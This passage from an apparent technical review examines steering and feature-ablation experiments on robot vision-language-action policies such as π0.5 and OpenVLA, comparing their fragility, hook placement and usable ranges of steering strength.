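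SAE features offer another way to find directions. In *Controlling Vision–Language–Action Policies through Sparse Latent Directions*, Khan, Boskov and colleagues steered the gripper of a simulated arm controlled by Magma, a policy built on the language model LLaMA-3. They used an SAE trained on LLaMA-3, not on robot data, and inserted it at layer 25. They collected pairs of inputs that differed only in whether the gripper should open or close, discarded features that were rarely active or that were often active in both cases, and averaged the remaining differences to get a difference-in-means vector in the SAE's feature space. During a run, they added a multiple of this vector to the features at the final action token and decoded the result back into an activation.

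On one task, putting a carrot on a plate, steering kept the gripper open for longer. Feature 4909 accounted for much of the effect, but amplifying it also activated many other features. The result is harder to interpret because the borrowed SAE was trained on text and may reconstruct a robot policy's activations poorly, which could by itself change the gripper's behaviour. A fair baseline would run the SAE without changing any features, and Khan and colleagues don't specify whether theirs did. Keeping the gripper open for longer is also a doubtful improvement in a task that requires the robot to hold a carrot.

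Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, trained their SAEs directly on π0.5 and OpenVLA. They wanted features that represent a general step of manipulation rather than one memorised recording. A general feature tends to switch on and off several times in an episode and to appear in many episodes, whereas a memorised one tends to stay on throughout a few similar episodes. The researchers labelled 30 features by hand and trained a classifier on statistics of these activation patterns. At layer 5 of π0.5's backbone, the classifier labelled only 32 of 2,044 features as general in the version fine-tuned on LIBERO, compared with 104 of 2,046 in the version fine-tuned on DROID, a much more varied set of recordings from real robots.

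They then steered with two of the general features. They added each feature's direction, scaled to length 1 and multiplied by a strength, to the activation at every token position from the tenth timestep onwards. This avoids the error introduced by replacing the activation with a reconstruction, as Khan and colleagues did.

The first feature is normally active when the hand is directly above an object it is about to grasp. Amplifying it made the robot approach the object and hover over it without picking it up. The second is normally active while the robot carries an object, and grows stronger near the destination. Amplifying it made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, as expected if later layers use the feature as a sign that the robot already holds the object. In one of these rollouts, the hand ran into the basket and pushed it away. Each feature had the same effect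 on all three tasks the researchers tried.

The robot's errors match what the features seemed to represent, which is good evidence that the features help determine its movements. The results are less promising for control, since both edits stopped the robot from doing its task. Swann and colleagues also report that steering with many features that had clear meanings had little or unpredictable effect, so the two successes don't indicate how often steering with such features will work.

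### Reasoning before moving

Robots that navigate by written directions ("go down the hall and stop by the window") offer a different target for steering. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) studies AwareVLN, a policy that sometimes writes out reasoning before it gives a discrete command (forward, left, right or stop). AwareVLN reasoned in about 12% of its decisions with its usual camera, but in 3% with a lower-mounted fisheye camera that matched the one on the researchers' real robot.

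To raise it, they took the difference in means between cases in which the policy reasoned and cases in which it acted directly, and added it at one layer, only at the first token of the output. Here α multiplies the raw difference, so α = 1 adds the full gap between the two averages. They tested 306 decisions with the fisheye camera and used random vectors as a control:

| Strength α | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
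|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning rate, mean vector | 20% | 55% | 90% | 100% |
| Reasoning rate, random vectors | 3.0% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 1.6% |

This is the cleanest result of the group because the effect is large, rises steadily with steering strength and depends on the direction. But the edit changes a choice made in text. It makes the policy more likely to choose a first word that begins reasoning, and the policy then writes the rest as a language model would. The robot moves differently only if the reasoning leads to a different command. The result therefore resembles successful steering of a chatbot and provides little evidence about continuous movement.

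Makowski and colleagues then tested the vector on a real robot, in more than 40 trials across eight scenes. AwareVLN first ran without steering. If an operator saw it get stuck in a loop or commit to a wrong turn, the researchers switched on steering at α = 3. Success rose from 37.2% to 74.4%. These percentages fit 43 trials, in which 16 succeeded without steering and 16 of the remaining 27 succeeded with it.

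That gain probably overstates the effect of steering. The researchers steered only after a failure and counted every earlier success, so the steered score could not fall below the unsteered one. The robot also got more time when it was steered, after a person had noticed the problem. Some of the 16 recoveries might have happened anyway, and the researchers did not give the same second chance to either the unsteered policy or one steered with a random vector.

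A smaller experiment in the same work comes closer to movement. DualVLN, another navigation policy, uses a diffusion-based action expert. Its developers trained the language part to output arrows instead of words like "left", but neurons associated with the words remained. Makowski and colleagues overrode these neurons as Häon and colleagues did, raising one concept and lowering its opposite. Favouring "left" over "right" increased left turns by 7.8% and reduced right turns by 3.0%. Favouring "forward" over "turn" cut left turns by 19.3% but right turns by only 0.8%, although a general "turn" concept should have affected both sides about equally. With only five episodes, the imbalance and some of the effect may be due to chance.

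### Task success and random directions

These results would be much easier to interpret if we knew both how often the steered robot still completes its task and what happens when researchers apply an equally large edit in a random direction. None of the five studies reports both measurements for the same closed-loop movement.

| Experiment | Task success under steering | Random-direction control |
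|---|---|---|
| Häon and colleagues, simulation | not reported | none |
| Häon and colleagues, real arm | not reported | one set of six neurons |
| Khan and colleagues | not reported | none |
| Swann and colleagues | not reported | size of movement only |
| Buurmeijer and colleagues | reported, but only for handling the object in the real-arm tests | none |
| Makowski and colleagues, reasoning | reported for the real robot, after a failed first attempt | simulation only |

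The missing success rates matter most for speed and height. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a fixed intervention of strength 20 cut OpenVLA's average success rate from 71.37% to 27.37% when it targeted height, and to 1.8% when it targeted speed. Häon and colleagues used override values of up to 20 on the same model. If the two scales are comparable, some of their largest displacements may have come from robots that were no longer doing the task, since an arm that swings past its target also covers more distance. Another method, *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, targets task success by deriving its edits from successful and failed rollouts.

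Steering with random directions is a useful control because a policy may react to any large disturbance. Swann and colleagues steered π0.5 with ten randomly chosen SAE features from each of eight layers, running five episodes per feature at a strength of 300. In the first layer of the action expert, these edits moved the hand a long way. The effect shrank with depth and was weaker in the backbone. Edits after the backbone's last layer had exactly zero effect, probably because the action expert reads intermediate results from the backbone, which those edits come too late to change. A displacement alone is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents "fast" or "up", especially early in the action expert. Hovering over the right object on three different tasks is stronger evidence because a random edit is unlikely to cause it, but Swann and colleagues did not count how often random features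 did.

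## Does the way a policy outputs actions decide how fragile it is?

In one test, slightly distorting the activations of a discrete policy, which picks its movements from a list, stopped it from working, while most continuous policies, which output exact numbers, kept working. One might expect the opposite, because a discrete policy moves exactly as before if an edit leaves its top-scoring token on top, whereas even a tiny edit can shift a continuous policy's movement. But the place of the edit matters at least as much as the output format. Removing a single feature from the action expert of π0.5, a continuous policy, can stop the robot from completing any task.

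### Two studies that compare policies

Grant and colleagues tested six policies with between 80 million and 7 billion parameters: OpenVLA-OFT, π0.5, X-VLA, SmolVLA, GR00T N1.5 and ACT, which is a small policy that controls two-armed robots without written instructions. The March 2026 version of their paper reports more than 394,000 rollouts on four sets of simulated tasks, including LIBERO. Newer versions report more than 420,000 and change some of the results.

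Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) compared OpenVLA and π0.5 on LIBERO in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at four layers of OpenVLA, four layers of π0.5's backbone and four of its action expert, with a separate SAE for each LIBERO suite.

To choose which features to test, the researchers first looked for important moments in the robot's movement. Software reduced the hand's path to the fewest points that straight lines could join while staying close to the real path. These points, about four to seven per rollout, often mark events such as a grasp or a release. The software grouped similar events by camera image, robot state and timing, then scored each feature by how sharply its activation spiked, rose or fell around them. This produced an "event-aligned" ranking without hand-labelled features. For comparison,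 the researchers also ranked features by average activation and drew some at random.

### Replacing activations with reconstructions

Replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions, without changing any features, tests how well a policy tolerates small errors spread over many directions. Jin and colleagues ran this test with ten rollouts per task.

| Where the reconstruction replaced the activation | Variance explained | Success, unedited | Success, reconstructed |
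|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 91.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 99.8% | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 (the last) | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 backbone, four layers | 96.3–99.6% | 96.8% | 95.8–97.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, four layers | 95.9–99.7% | 96.4% | 95.8–97.2% |

Reconstruction quality doesn't predict task success. OpenVLA failed every task even though the reconstruction explained 99.9% of the variance, while π0.5's success rate didn't drop with 95.9% explained.

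Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenVLA's action tokens. Suppose its 256 bins, numbered from 0, evenly divide the range from −1 to 1. Bin 140 then stands for a movement of about 0.098 and bin 128 for one of about 0.004. If the intact network scores bin 140 at 5.2 and bin 128 at 5.1, it picks bin 140 and the hand moves. If a reconstruction error lowers bin 140's score by 0.1 and raises bin 128's by 0.1, the network picks bin 128 and the hand almost stops.

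Switching to the neighbouring bin, 141, would change the command by only about 0.008, the width of one bin. But the network treats bins as separate words, so the second-highest-scoring bin can be far from the highest-scoring one. In a policy that outputs numbers directly, a small error usually changes the number only a little.

OpenVLA also produces its seven tokens one after another, so a wrong token can affect those that follow. The closed loop then makes the error worse. In most failed rollouts, the commands shrank to nearly zero and stayed there. Because the arm did not move, the next camera image was the same as the last and gave the policy no new information that might have changed its next action.

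The SAEs may also have lost information that OpenVLA needed, so the bins may not be the whole explanation. At layer 16, only 3.1% of the SAE's 32,768 features were ever active. A few directions may account for most of the variance in OpenVLA's activations, so an SAE could explain 99.9% of the variance and still miss small differences that matter for movement. Some evidence of this loss comes from LIBERO-Spatial, where a probe predicted rollout success with 97.6% balanced accuracy from OpenVLA's raw activations but only 79.4% from the SAE features.

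A fairer comparison is between OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, which have the same 7-billion-parameter backbone. When Grant and colleagues inserted SAEs into OpenVLA, success was zero at every layer except the last. With OpenVLA-OFT, which outputs actions by regression, they reported 99.2% success. The newer version on their project page gives a lower average of 80.1% over all 32 layers and four suites, compared with 95.4% without an SAE. By that measure, the SAEs did reduce OpenVLA-OFT's success, but much less than OpenVLA's.

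This makes the output format the most likely cause of OpenVLA's failure, but OpenVLA-OFT also differs in that it predicts eight timesteps at once and doesn't generate its numbers in sequence. Neither study tested π0-FAST, which emits discrete tokens but compresses whole action chunks into them. Such a test would help separate these causes.

### Averaging over positions

Some kinds of reconstruction error can still harm a policy that outputs continuous actions. π0.5 plans 50 timesteps at once in Grant and colleagues' setup, and its action expert has a separate position for each. One can run the SAE on each position separately, or average the activations over all 50, reconstruct the average and write the result back to every position. Averaging, also called mean-pooling, takes less compute but erases the differences between positions. If three positions hold the values 2, 0 and −2, standing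 for "down", "stay" and "up", each gets 0 after averaging.

In the March version, Grant and colleagues compared the two on LIBERO-10 with 2,500 rollouts per condition. π0.5 succeeded in 74.5% without an SAE, 69.9% with per-position reconstruction and 0.4% with averaging, although the averaged SAEs still explained 95–98% of the variance in what they reconstructed. The newer version extends the comparison to all four suites and five policies:

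| Policy | Output method | Unedited | Each position separately | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | regression | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| π0.5, action expert | flow matching | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| X-VLA | flow matching | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.7% |
| SmolVLA, action expert | flow matching | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5, diffusion part | diffusion and flow matching | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

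Averaging ruined only OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. X-VLA did far better with averaging than with per-position reconstruction, GR00T N1.5 did slightly better, and SmolVLA did about the same. Grant and colleagues think that activations in these three policies are nearly the same at every position, so averaging removes little that the policy needs. The size of X-VLA's gain is uncertain, because in March they reported 92–98% success for it with per-position reconstruction, not 50.6%. Their latest version adds that X-VLA and GR00T tolerate averaging only if the reconstruction is added to the original activation as a residual. Adding to the activation disrupts it less than replacing it, because the original differences between positions can survive.

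π0.5, X-VLA and SmolVLA all use flow matching, yet they responded to averaging in three different ways. X-VLA also lost almost half its success under per-position reconstruction, even though the SAEs explained about 99% of the variance. A policy's output format therefore says little about its tolerance unless one also knows how it organises information inside.

### Removing single features from the backbone and the action expert

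Replacing an activation with its reconstruction disturbs everything slightly. To disturb one thing a lot, Jin and colleagues set a single SAE feature to zero and left the rest of the activation alone:

h′ = h − zᵢdᵢ

Here zᵢ is the feature's activation and dᵢ is its direction. The reconstruction error never enters the network, so this test works even on OpenVLA. The researchers tested the top five features of each ranking in OpenVLA and the top three in π0.5. They zeroed one feature at a time throughout each rollout, with five rollouts per task. The table gives average success rates.

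| Where they zeroed a feature | Unedited | Event-aligned features | Most active features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 0 | 96.8% | 94.7% | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 0 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.7% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 73.0% |
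| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

π0.5 tolerated the reconstruction errors that stopped OpenVLA, but removing one well-chosen feature from its action expert did far more damage than removing any single feature from OpenVLA. The choice of feature matters, because removing random ones lowered the expert's performance by only 0.7 to 23.4 points.

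The collapse recurred on LIBERO-Goal when Jin and colleagues repeated the layer 17 test with three independently trained SAEs and 100 new starting arrangements. Success fell by 67.0 to 88.7 points. The features also affect tasks other than the one used to select them. In a milder test that reduced features to 70% of their normal activation, success fell by 24.0 points on the selection task and by 26.9 points on a different task. The features probably contribute to movements that many tasks share, such as reaching and grasping.

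Part of the damage comes from the size of the edit. Jin and colleagues reduced a selected feature at layer 17 to 60% of its normal activation, measured how far this moved the activation, and then moved it equally far in directions found without an SAE. Success fell from 99.0% to 77.0% with the SAE feature and to 89.0% with a random direction, so the random edit did a little under half as much damage. In OpenVLA, none of the matched edits had a measurable effect, and success stayed between 70.5% and 73.0%, compared with 72.0% unedited. Discrete output may help here, because a modest edit won't change the output if the winning bin leads by a wide margin. However, the edits may also have been smaller relative to OpenVLA's activations.

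Removing any single feature from the π0.5 backbone had little effect, but removing many at once sometimes did. When Jin and colleagues zeroed 16 random active features together at layer 0, success fell from 97.8% to 8.0% on LIBERO-Goal and from 98.8% to 53.3% on LIBERO-Object. The same treatment at layer 16 changed success by about two points at most. This is probably because the action expert reads stored results from all 18 backbone layers, and an edit after one layer changes only what later layers store. An edit after layer 0 therefore affects 17 layers' stored results, while an edit after layer 16 affects only one layer's.

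The same wiring might explain why, when Grant and colleagues used averaged reconstructions in the backbone, success was zero at layers 0 to 13 but 75–85% at layers 14 to 17. They suggest the reason is that late backbone activations are similar at every position. But late edits also affect fewer of the expert's layers, which would produce much the same pattern.

Edits inside the expert change the activations that directly produce movement, and their effects build up during a rollout. Using starting arrangements from which the unedited policy succeeded, Jin and colleagues zeroed a top event-aligned feature at layer 17 for different lengths of time. Success was 83.9% when they zeroed it for the last ten timesteps before the expected end of the task, 71.1% for the last 30, and 16.7% for the whole rollout. Success was 58.3% when they zeroed it for an earlier stretch of 30 timesteps, so timing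 matters as well as duration. Two of the twelve tasks never failed, even when the feature was zeroed for the whole rollout.

### Activations from the wrong task

A failure in the backbone can also look different from one in the action expert. Grant and colleagues recorded a policy's activations during a successful rollout of one task, then wrote them into the policy at every timestep while it attempted another. With activations from the wrong task in π0.5's backbone, the robot stalled until the 520-step limit. With wrong activations in the expert, it reached for the wrong places. The researchers conclude that the backbone represents what to do and the expert how to do it.

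SmolVLA fits this division less well. When Grant and colleagues edited the expert, the injected task dominated the robot's movement in 78.6% of cases, compared with 25.6% when they edited the backbone.

When activations from a recorded task were injected into π0.5's expert, the robot's movements resembled those of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 rollouts, and the robot completed its actual task in 2.6%. Random vectors of the same length produced the recorded task's movements in only 22% of 50 rollouts, with no tasks completed, so the direction of the injected activations matters. However, the injection overwrote all 50 action positions at layers 16 and 17, the last two of the expert. Almost everything that determines the movement then comes from the recording, so a close replay is expected. The result is therefore weak evidence about smaller steering edits, which leave most of the activation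 in place.

The latest version repeats the experiment on a real UR10e arm. Injection redirected the arm to the recorded task in 26 of 26 rollouts in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. The arm never switched to that task without injection or with a random vector. When the researchers moved the target object 10 to 15 cm, the arm still went to the recorded position in all 50 rollouts and closed its hand there, whether or not there was anything to grasp.

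Grant and colleagues propose using these patterns to diagnose failures. A stall would suggest a problem in the backbone, and a confident reach for the wrong place would suggest one in the expert. This may help with policies that have both parts, but stalls have other causes. OpenVLA, which has no action expert, stalled because of reconstruction errors. When Jin and colleagues removed a feature from π0.5's expert, one arm became unstable until time ran out, a failure that fits neither pattern.

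### Why the ablation results disagree

Jin and colleagues found that ablating (removing) one feature can stop π0.5, but in March Grant and colleagues reported that ablating two to five features in the same policy had no significant effect (p = 0.975). Success rose by 3.3 points on average.

Grant and colleagues later decided that the large effects they first found were inflated because their hook, the code that intercepts and edits activations, was in the wrong place. In those early results, removing a single feature, number 3259, cut success from 90% to zero, and removing the features for "put" cut it from 100% to 5% on LIBERO-Goal.

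The update that a transformer layer adds to an activation has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, and a block of neurons called the MLP then processes each position separately:

h_out = h_in + attention update + MLP update

A hook on the layer's output edits the whole sum, while a hook on the MLP's output edits only the last term. Suppose a feature has a value of 8 in h_in and the layer's two updates each add 1, for a total of 10. Zeroing the feature at the layer's output removes all 10, including what earlier layers contributed. Zeroing it at the MLP's output removes 1 and leaves 9. Grant and colleagues' dramatic results came from hooks on the layer's output, while the null result came from hooks on the MLP's output.

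Both hooks are legitimate, but an SAE should edit the kind of activation it was trained on. In their newer version, Grant and colleagues say they use the MLP's output because they trained their SAEs there. If they had also trained the SAEs there in March, the first experiments applied them to activations they weren't trained on, and this mismatch caused some of the damage. Jin and colleagues trained and applied their SAEs at the layer's output, so this objection doesn't apply to them.

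They also compared the two hook locations directly, at layer 31 of OpenVLA on LIBERO-Spatial. Zeroing the top event-aligned features left success at 75.2% with SAEs on the MLP's output and 51.6% with SAEs on the layer's output. Hook placement can make a large difference even when each SAE matches its hook.

The two groups also removed different kinds of features. Grant and colleagues chose features linked to a concept, such as "open" or "bowl". A policy may represent such a concept in several features, so the others could make up for the loss of a few. Jin and colleagues chose features that change at important moments of a movement or are highly active. Removing a highly active feature is a large edit because the feature contributes a lot to the activation.

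One comparison by Grant and colleagues seems to support this explanation. Removing features that correlate with the robot's commands lowered success from 93% to 79%, whereas removing concept features left it at 93%. However, the March version labels the second 93% "no ablation", so the comparison may not be fair.

Hook placement and feature choice don't fully explain the conflicting results. In their newer version, Grant and colleagues again removed single concept features, with hooks on the MLP's output, and found severe effects. In most layers of π0.5's expert and GR00T's diffusion part, at least 40% of concept-task combinations lost at least half their success. In OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA and SmolVLA, fewer than 10% did at almost every layer. These figures are hard to reconcile with the March null result, even though the type of hook and the way of choosing features are the same.

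On balance, the evidence suggests that π0.5's expert has features it can't work without. Jin and colleagues' result held across SAEs and starting arrangements, and Grant and colleagues' newer data support the same conclusion. The null result suggests that removing a few features with a recognisable meaning may have no effect, but it does not show that the expert is robust.

### What is known about ACT and diffusion policies

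ACT outputs continuous actions without a language model, so it might look like a useful test case. Its decoder takes camera images and a short internal code and predicts 100 timesteps of joint movements for both arms at once. When Grant and colleagues injected activations from one of its two tasks into the other, the actions were bit-for-bit identical to those of the unedited policy. They took this as evidence that ACT's representations are entirely specific to each task.

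A simpler explanation is that the edit never reached the output. Any change to the activations that produce continuous actions should alter at least the last decimal places. Grant and colleagues warn that in some policies a hook on a layer's output has no effect because the software bypasses that point, and they describe the ACT injection as a "no-op", meaning it did nothing. ACT did fail when they disturbed its camera images. Hiding the main workspace cut success from 100% to 10%, and adding random noise cut it to zero. But these tests changed the input rather than editing the activations directly, so how well ACT tolerates steering is unknown.

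Neither study tested a plain diffusion policy, one without a large vision-language model. COAST's experiments include Diffusion Policy, but they aim to raise task success rather than identify which edits break it. The closest evidence on fragility comes from the diffusion part of GR00T N1.5, which resembles π0.5's expert. It lost only about four points under per-position reconstruction, but removing single features often did severe damage, and zeroing the whole output of any one of its 16 layers reduced success to zero. But GR00T's diffusion part also receives information from a large vision-language model, and a small policy trained on a single task may organise its activations differently.

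## How narrow is the range of usable steering strengths?

The usable range of steering strengths is narrow in some cases and not in others. In π0.5's action expert, a small change in the strength of one feature can make a robot that usually succeeds fail almost every time. Amplifying a different feature in the same expert by 50% made the robot lift a bowl several centimetres higher with no failures, and some other policies barely react to much larger edits. In most experiments, the width of the usable range is unknown because the researchers measured either the damage or the intended change, but not both.

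### A definition and a worked example

Let B(s) be the average value of the behaviour one wants to change, measured at steering strength s, and let S(s) be the success rate. Let s₀ be the strength that leaves the network unedited, which is 0 for an added vector and 1 for a factor that multiplies a feature. The usable range is then:

U(δ, ε) = { s : |B(s) − B(s₀)| ≥ δ and S(s₀) − S(s) ≤ ε }

Here δ is the smallest change worth having, and ε is the largest acceptable loss of success. Both depend on the job. A loss of five percentage points might not matter in a laboratory but could be far too much in a warehouse.

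Jin and colleagues published a curve with both measurements. They scaled feature 21, in layer 5 of π0.5's action expert, while the simulated robot put a bowl on a stove. They compared the bowl's maximum height with its height in unedited rollouts from the same 30 starting arrangements.

| Scale of feature 21 | Change in bowl height | 95% confidence interval | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −14.08 cm | −14.46 to −13.68 | 0 of 30 |
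| 0.5 | −0.46 cm | −0.94 to 0.04 | 29 of 30 |
| 1 (unedited) | 0 | – | 30 of 30 |
| 1.5 | +0.95 cm | 0.43 to 1.46 | 29 of 30 |
| 2 | +0.59 cm | 0.09 to 1.11 | 30 of 30 |

With δ = 0.5 cm and ε = 5 points, scales of 1.5 and 2 meet both conditions, and the values between them probably do too. A scale of 0 changes the height by far more than δ, but the robot fails every time. A scale of 0.5 lowers success by only 3.3 points but changes the height too little. The lower edge of the usable range is between 1 and 1.5, and the upper edge is unknown because the test stopped at 2.

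The usable range depends heavily on δ, the change the user needs. If δ is 1 cm, no tested scale is usable. Even at 0.5 cm the result is uncertain, because both confidence intervals extend below that value. Thirty rollouts are also too few to check a five-point limit, because a policy that succeeds in all 30 could still have a true failure rate of almost 10%.

A strength should also count as usable only if its effect is clearly larger than that of a random edit. Amplifying feature 21 by a factor of 1.5 made the robot lift the bowl 2.24 cm higher than amplifying a random feature by the same factor did. The random feature must therefore have lowered the lift by about 1.3 cm, which makes the effect of feature 21 more convincing. Feature 628 failed this test because amplifying it made the robot lift a milk carton higher than usual, but no higher than amplifying a random feature did.

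### The switch in π0.5

Jin and colleagues also scaled features at four layers of the action expert by factors from 0 to 1 on LIBERO-10, the suite of longer tasks. At every layer, the success rate rose from near zero to its normal level as the factor increased. Most of that rise happened within a narrow range of factors.

Even partial suppression can fall outside the usable range when ε = 5 points, as in their other tests, where reductions to 60% and 70% lowered success by 22 to 27 points.

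A steep curve may mean that most rollouts start to succeed at similar steering scales. Suppose each rollout has a threshold, a scale below which the robot fails and above which it succeeds. The success rate at a given scale is then the share of rollouts with lower thresholds. If the thresholds were spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.9, the success rate would rise by about 14 percentage points for every 0.1 increase in scale. If they all fell between 0.5 and 0.6, the entire rise would happen in that interval. A success rate of 50% would mean that half of the rollouts fail, not that the robot makes half of the intended change.

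This sweep recorded only success, so it can show that some strengths are unusable, but not that any are usable. The robot's motion may change well before the task fails. Jin and colleagues found some evidence of this in OpenVLA when they zeroed features in the last layer and measured how far the hand strayed from its unedited path. Among rollouts that succeeded both with and without the edit, the average deviation was 4.5 cm for features selected because they change at key moments of a movement, compared with 1.8 cm for random features. But zeroing the selected features had also lowered OpenVLA's success rate by about 19 points across the four suites. The deviation could also be in any direction, so it shows that the edits disturbed the movement, but not that they could control it.

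### Other policies tolerate larger edits

Grant and colleagues compared four policies and found a much wider spread. They also multiplied SAE features by a factor α, which changes the activation by:

h′ − h = (α − 1) · z · d

Here z is the feature's normal activation and d is its direction, so the size of the edit depends on the distance between α and 1. At α = −3, the edit is four times the feature's normal contribution, because it removes the feature and adds three times as much in the opposite direction. The table shows their results alongside those of Jin and colleagues.

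| Policy | Factor α | Edit, as a multiple of the feature's contribution | Task success | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, feature 21 | 0 | 1 | 0 of 30 | bowl 14.1 cm lower |
| π0.5, feature 21 | 2 | 1 | 30 of 30 | bowl 0.6 cm higher |
| π0.5, action expert | −3 | 4 | down 84 points | not reported |
| GR00T N1.5, diffusion part | 9 | 8 | down 68 points | not reported |
| OpenVLA-OFT | −3 | 4 | down 6 points | not reported |
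| SmolVLA | 5 | 4 | down 3 points | not reported |

π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT reacted very differently to the same factor, so extreme sensitivity isn't a property of all robot policies. The comparison with SmolVLA is weaker because its features were amplified, while those of π0.5 were reversed. GR00T also received an edit twice as large as the others, and might have done better with a smaller one.

A policy that tolerates steering may still have no usable range, because the steered features may have little effect on its movements. This may be true of OpenVLA-OFT. Grant and colleagues found that removing single concept features left its success unchanged in 92% of the concept-task pairs they tested. For SmolVLA the share was 28%, so its features seem to matter more. Without a measurement of the intended behaviour, neither policy's usable range is known.

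Grant and colleagues suggest three reasons why some policies are fragile: manipulation requires very precise movements, errors accumulate across a chunk of 50 actions, and policies that only imitate demonstrations never learn to correct their own mistakes. The first and third reasons apply to all four policies, so neither can explain why two were so robust.

The timing of an edit also matters. When Grant and colleagues removed features from GR00T only during the early part of a rollout, average success fell from 100% to 70.3%, almost as low as when they removed them throughout (69.5%). Removing them only in the middle or only at the end left success at about 86%. In π0.5, steering did the most harm while the robot was carrying an object. A strength that is safe in one phase of a task may therefore be unsafe in another, and a single strength used for the whole rollout has to be safe in the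 most sensitive phase.

### Boosting figures that do not fit together

The March version of Grant and colleagues' paper includes other results on amplifying π0.5's features, which would suggest a fairly wide usable range if they were reliable. According to one passage, success fell by 14% when the researchers amplified features to 7 times their natural size and by 50.7% at 15 times.

The table that the passage cites lists neither strength. It gives a success rate of 5.7% at a boost of +1.0, compared with 97.1% without steering, so a boost of 1 appears to do far more damage than a boost of 15. The text and the table's caption also differ on whether the researchers edited the output of the whole layer or only that of its MLP, a choice that had already inflated some of their other results.

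The two sets of figures may also use different scales. Under the definition in the newer version, a factor of 1.0 leaves a feature unchanged, so it can't cause failures. The +1.0 in the March table must therefore measure something else, perhaps an amount added to the feature.

The newer version omits these boosting figures, and Grant and colleagues leave a proper sweep of strengths to future work. It is safest to disregard the results at 7 and 15 times. The comparison of four policies appears in both versions, but its scale may have the same ambiguity. If the factors measured what the researchers added to each feature, the edits would be 3, 9, 3 and 5 times the feature's contribution instead of 4, 8, 4 and 4, but the difference between π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT would remain.

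### Lifting a bowl higher without failures

The best evidence that π0.5 has a usable range comes from two bowl-placement tasks. On each task, Jin and colleagues tested six features in layer 5 of the action expert, three chosen by ranking and three at random. They varied each feature's scale from 0 to 2 and measured how high the robot lifted the bowl.

One feature stood out on each task. At a scale of 1.5, feature 948 raised the average lift by 6.1 cm on one task, and the robot succeeded in all 30 rollouts. At the same scale, feature 846 raised it by 7.2 cm on the other task, and the robot succeeded in all 20 rollouts. The lift also increased at several other scales. A scale of 1.5 was usable for both features even with a demanding δ of 5 cm.

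These results are consistent with the switch-like curve. That curve covers scales below 1, which weaken features the policy may need, whereas the higher lifts came from scales above 1. A usable range can lie entirely on one side of the unedited value. For example, removing feature 21's contribution made every rollout fail, but doubling it, an equally large edit, did no measurable harm.

Finding such a feature is harder than steering with it. Feature 948 was one of the randomly drawn features, so the ranking method had not identified it. Jin and colleagues singled out the two successes from the twelve task-feature combinations they tested, so the effect would probably be smaller in a new test. Their additional experiments with different SAEs and features produced a much smaller gain of 0.95 cm for feature 21.

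Amplification also seems able to adjust a movement but not to start one. When Jin and colleagues gave π0.5 an unrelated instruction that did not involve handling objects, it still put the bowl on the stove in 9 of 30 rollouts. Under that instruction, the lift was on average 4.1 cm lower with feature 21 amplified than without the edit, so the usable range they found for the normal instruction did not apply.

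### Trials on a real arm

Jin and colleagues then tried feature scaling on a real robot, one arm of a Mobile ALOHA platform. They fine-tuned π0.5 to approach the red or yellow chips on a table, as instructed. They varied the chips' positions so that the robot had to look for the right colour rather than repeat a memorised path. They also trained new SAEs on activations from the real robot.

All of these trials used a restricted range of scales for safety. Strong edits had made the policy collapse in simulation, and on hardware they could cause large movements that endanger the robot and the people near it. The arm carried out 30 actions per second and requested a new chunk every 50 actions, so it could follow a bad chunk for more than a second and a half before the policy used new camera images.

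Within the restricted range, scaling features changed how close the hand came to the correct chips. The effect was clearest at layer 17, the last layer of the expert, where stronger suppression left the hand farther away. Results at earlier layers were noisier. These results confirm that the features affect real movements, but scaling them only made the robot worse at following its instruction. Jin and colleagues did not reliably control which colour the robot approached, and they leave finding safe limits for feature scales to future work.

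They also tested the neuron-overriding method of Häon and colleagues on the same task, with the neutral instruction "Approach the chips." They steered with six vectors associated with red or yellow, or with six random ones, at a strength of 10, with ten rollouts per condition. The effects of the colour vectors varied widely and overlapped with those of the random vectors, so a strength of 10 had no reliable effect on this task. Häon and colleagues had used the same strength to make another robot carry objects lower. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better than steering.

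### Scaling a policy's starting noise

Diffusion and flow-matching policies produce actions by refining random noise, so changing that noise can also disturb them. The noise is an input, not an activation, but it is a useful comparison because its size is easy to control. In *LoRN*, Liu, Anwar and colleagues (2026) multiplied the noise by a factor c and measured how often the robot still succeeded. Two of the policies they tested were world-action models, which generate a video of the expected future along with the robot's actions.

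As with feature scaling, one policy broke after a change of a few percent while another tolerated a tenfold reduction. Cosmos3-Edge failed when c was below 0.95 or above 1.05, whereas DreamZero-14B kept its normal success rate from 0.1 to 1.2 and had failed by 1.5. These ranges show tolerance rather than usable steering strengths, because Liu and colleagues did not measure any intended change in behaviour.

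Geometry offers a partial explanation. If the noise consists of N independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, its length is almost always close to √N. The relative variation in that length is about:

1 / √(2N)

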